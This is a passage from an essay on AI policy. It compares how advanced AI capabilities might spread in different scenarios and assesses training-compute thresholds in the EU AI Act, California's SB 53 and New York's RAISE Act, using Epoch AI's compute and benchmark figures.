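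Byrnes thinks that, once the method is known, one gaming graphics card could be enough to both train and run a general machine intelligence. If so, the method would be the secret worth protecting, and it might fit in a short paper. According to Pilz and colleagues, unpublished algorithms now spread mainly when employees change companies, and also through leaks and independent discovery. Others could therefore build their own system within days of publication, or perhaps within a few years if the discoverers kept the method secret.

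Compute thresholds would be useless for finding these developers. The card in Byrnes's estimate performs 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second, so it would take about 3,800 years to reach 10²⁵ operations. Export controls couldn't keep gaming cards out of a country for long either. The most important decision would be whether to publish the method. Once it was published, governments would have to rely on defences and on laws against harmful use.

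**A small core with a large outside memory.** People would need the store as well as the core. If an ordinary encyclopaedia were enough, this case would differ little from the previous two, since Pouransari and colleagues' Wikipedia store is only 21 gigabytes. Even their 70-terabyte collection of web text would fit on four large hard drives. The store would be a real obstacle only if it contained something scarce, such as private medical records or a company's own collection of worked procedures.

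The owner of a scarce store could run it as an online service, watch what people searched for and cut off anyone who misused it. A developer could also leave dangerous material out of both the core and the store. But a user with that material could add it, and a core that was good at learning would be able to use it.

| | Large to discover and to run | Large to discover, small to run | Small for both, once the method is known | Small core, large outside memory |
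|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could obtain it | A few companies and governments; others as customers | Anyone who gets the file | Anyone who learns the method | Anyone with the core and a good enough store |
| How soon after the first developer | Perhaps 4 to 20 years for a developer with a thousandth of the budget | At once after a release or leak; perhaps months by distillation | Days after publication; perhaps years if it stays secret | As soon as both the core and the store are available |
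| Compute thresholds | Cover every developer | Cover the discoverer but not those who copy | Cover almost nobody | Cover the core's developer only if training it took a lot of compute |
| Chip export controls | Slow both training and use | Slow discovery; limit the number of copies | Limit the number of copies | Limit the number of copies; don't restrict the store |
| Security of model files | Useful, though a thief also needs hardware | Most important, until the first leak | Little use; secrecy of the method matters more | Protects the core; a scarce store needs protection too |
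| Release decisions | Release helps only those with enough hardware | Release is permanent and helps everyone | Publishing the method is the decision that counts | Release of the core is permanent; the owner can still restrict the store |

### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws already depend on training compute. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also apply these requirements to a model below the threshold, or change the threshold.

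California's SB 53, from 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student would have fallen far below that threshold. Training it on R1's examples would cost about $750, at $2 an hour for a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Later amendments brought the New York act closer to California's.

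Developers can calculate whether a model will cross a training compute threshold before training starts, and so before anyone can test what the model can do. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies from oversight. Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest spenders will usually be the first to encounter dangerous abilities, so overseeing them can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

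The main objection is that training compute has become a poor guide to ability. Epoch AI's data for its study of open-weight models includes estimates of training compute:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
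| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |

The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers GPT-4 but not the much stronger Kimi K2.5. Grok 4 scored less than a point above DeepSeek-V3.2 with more than 100 times the compute, although Epoch AI labels the compute figure for Grok 4 as speculative. A small model may never reach the threshold. By the usual formula, a dense model with 3 billion parameters would have to train on about 560 trillion tokens, nearly twice the estimated stock of public human text.

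Regulators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but it would soon cover many harmless models. At a sixfold yearly gain, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 4.6 × 10²³ in three years, only slightly more than the 3-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. It makes more sense to use compute to decide which models to test first, and to base the developer's obligations on the results. The Commission can do this for models below the threshold because it has the power to designate them, but only if it knows they exist. It will hear about a popular open-weight model, but perhaps not about one that a company or government keeps private.

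Another objection is that rules for a few large developers can't stop an ability from spreading. Pilz and colleagues accept this, but see value in oversight before the ability spreads. During that time, governments could require the leading developers to test their models and report the results, and the developers could use their stronger models to build defences, for example by fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. If the current lags hold, they would have between four months and a year. That might be enough time to fix flaws in a browser, but it would be much less useful in biology, where even a better model may not find a cure for something a weaker one helped to design. Dangerous models in biology might also need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train.

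A newer problem is that the leaders may not always be above the threshold, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Lawmakers could instead regulate developers by their total spending on compute, not by the number of operations used for each model. This would still miss someone who trained a general intelligence on a gaming card, but it would cover the companies able to run millions of copies of it.
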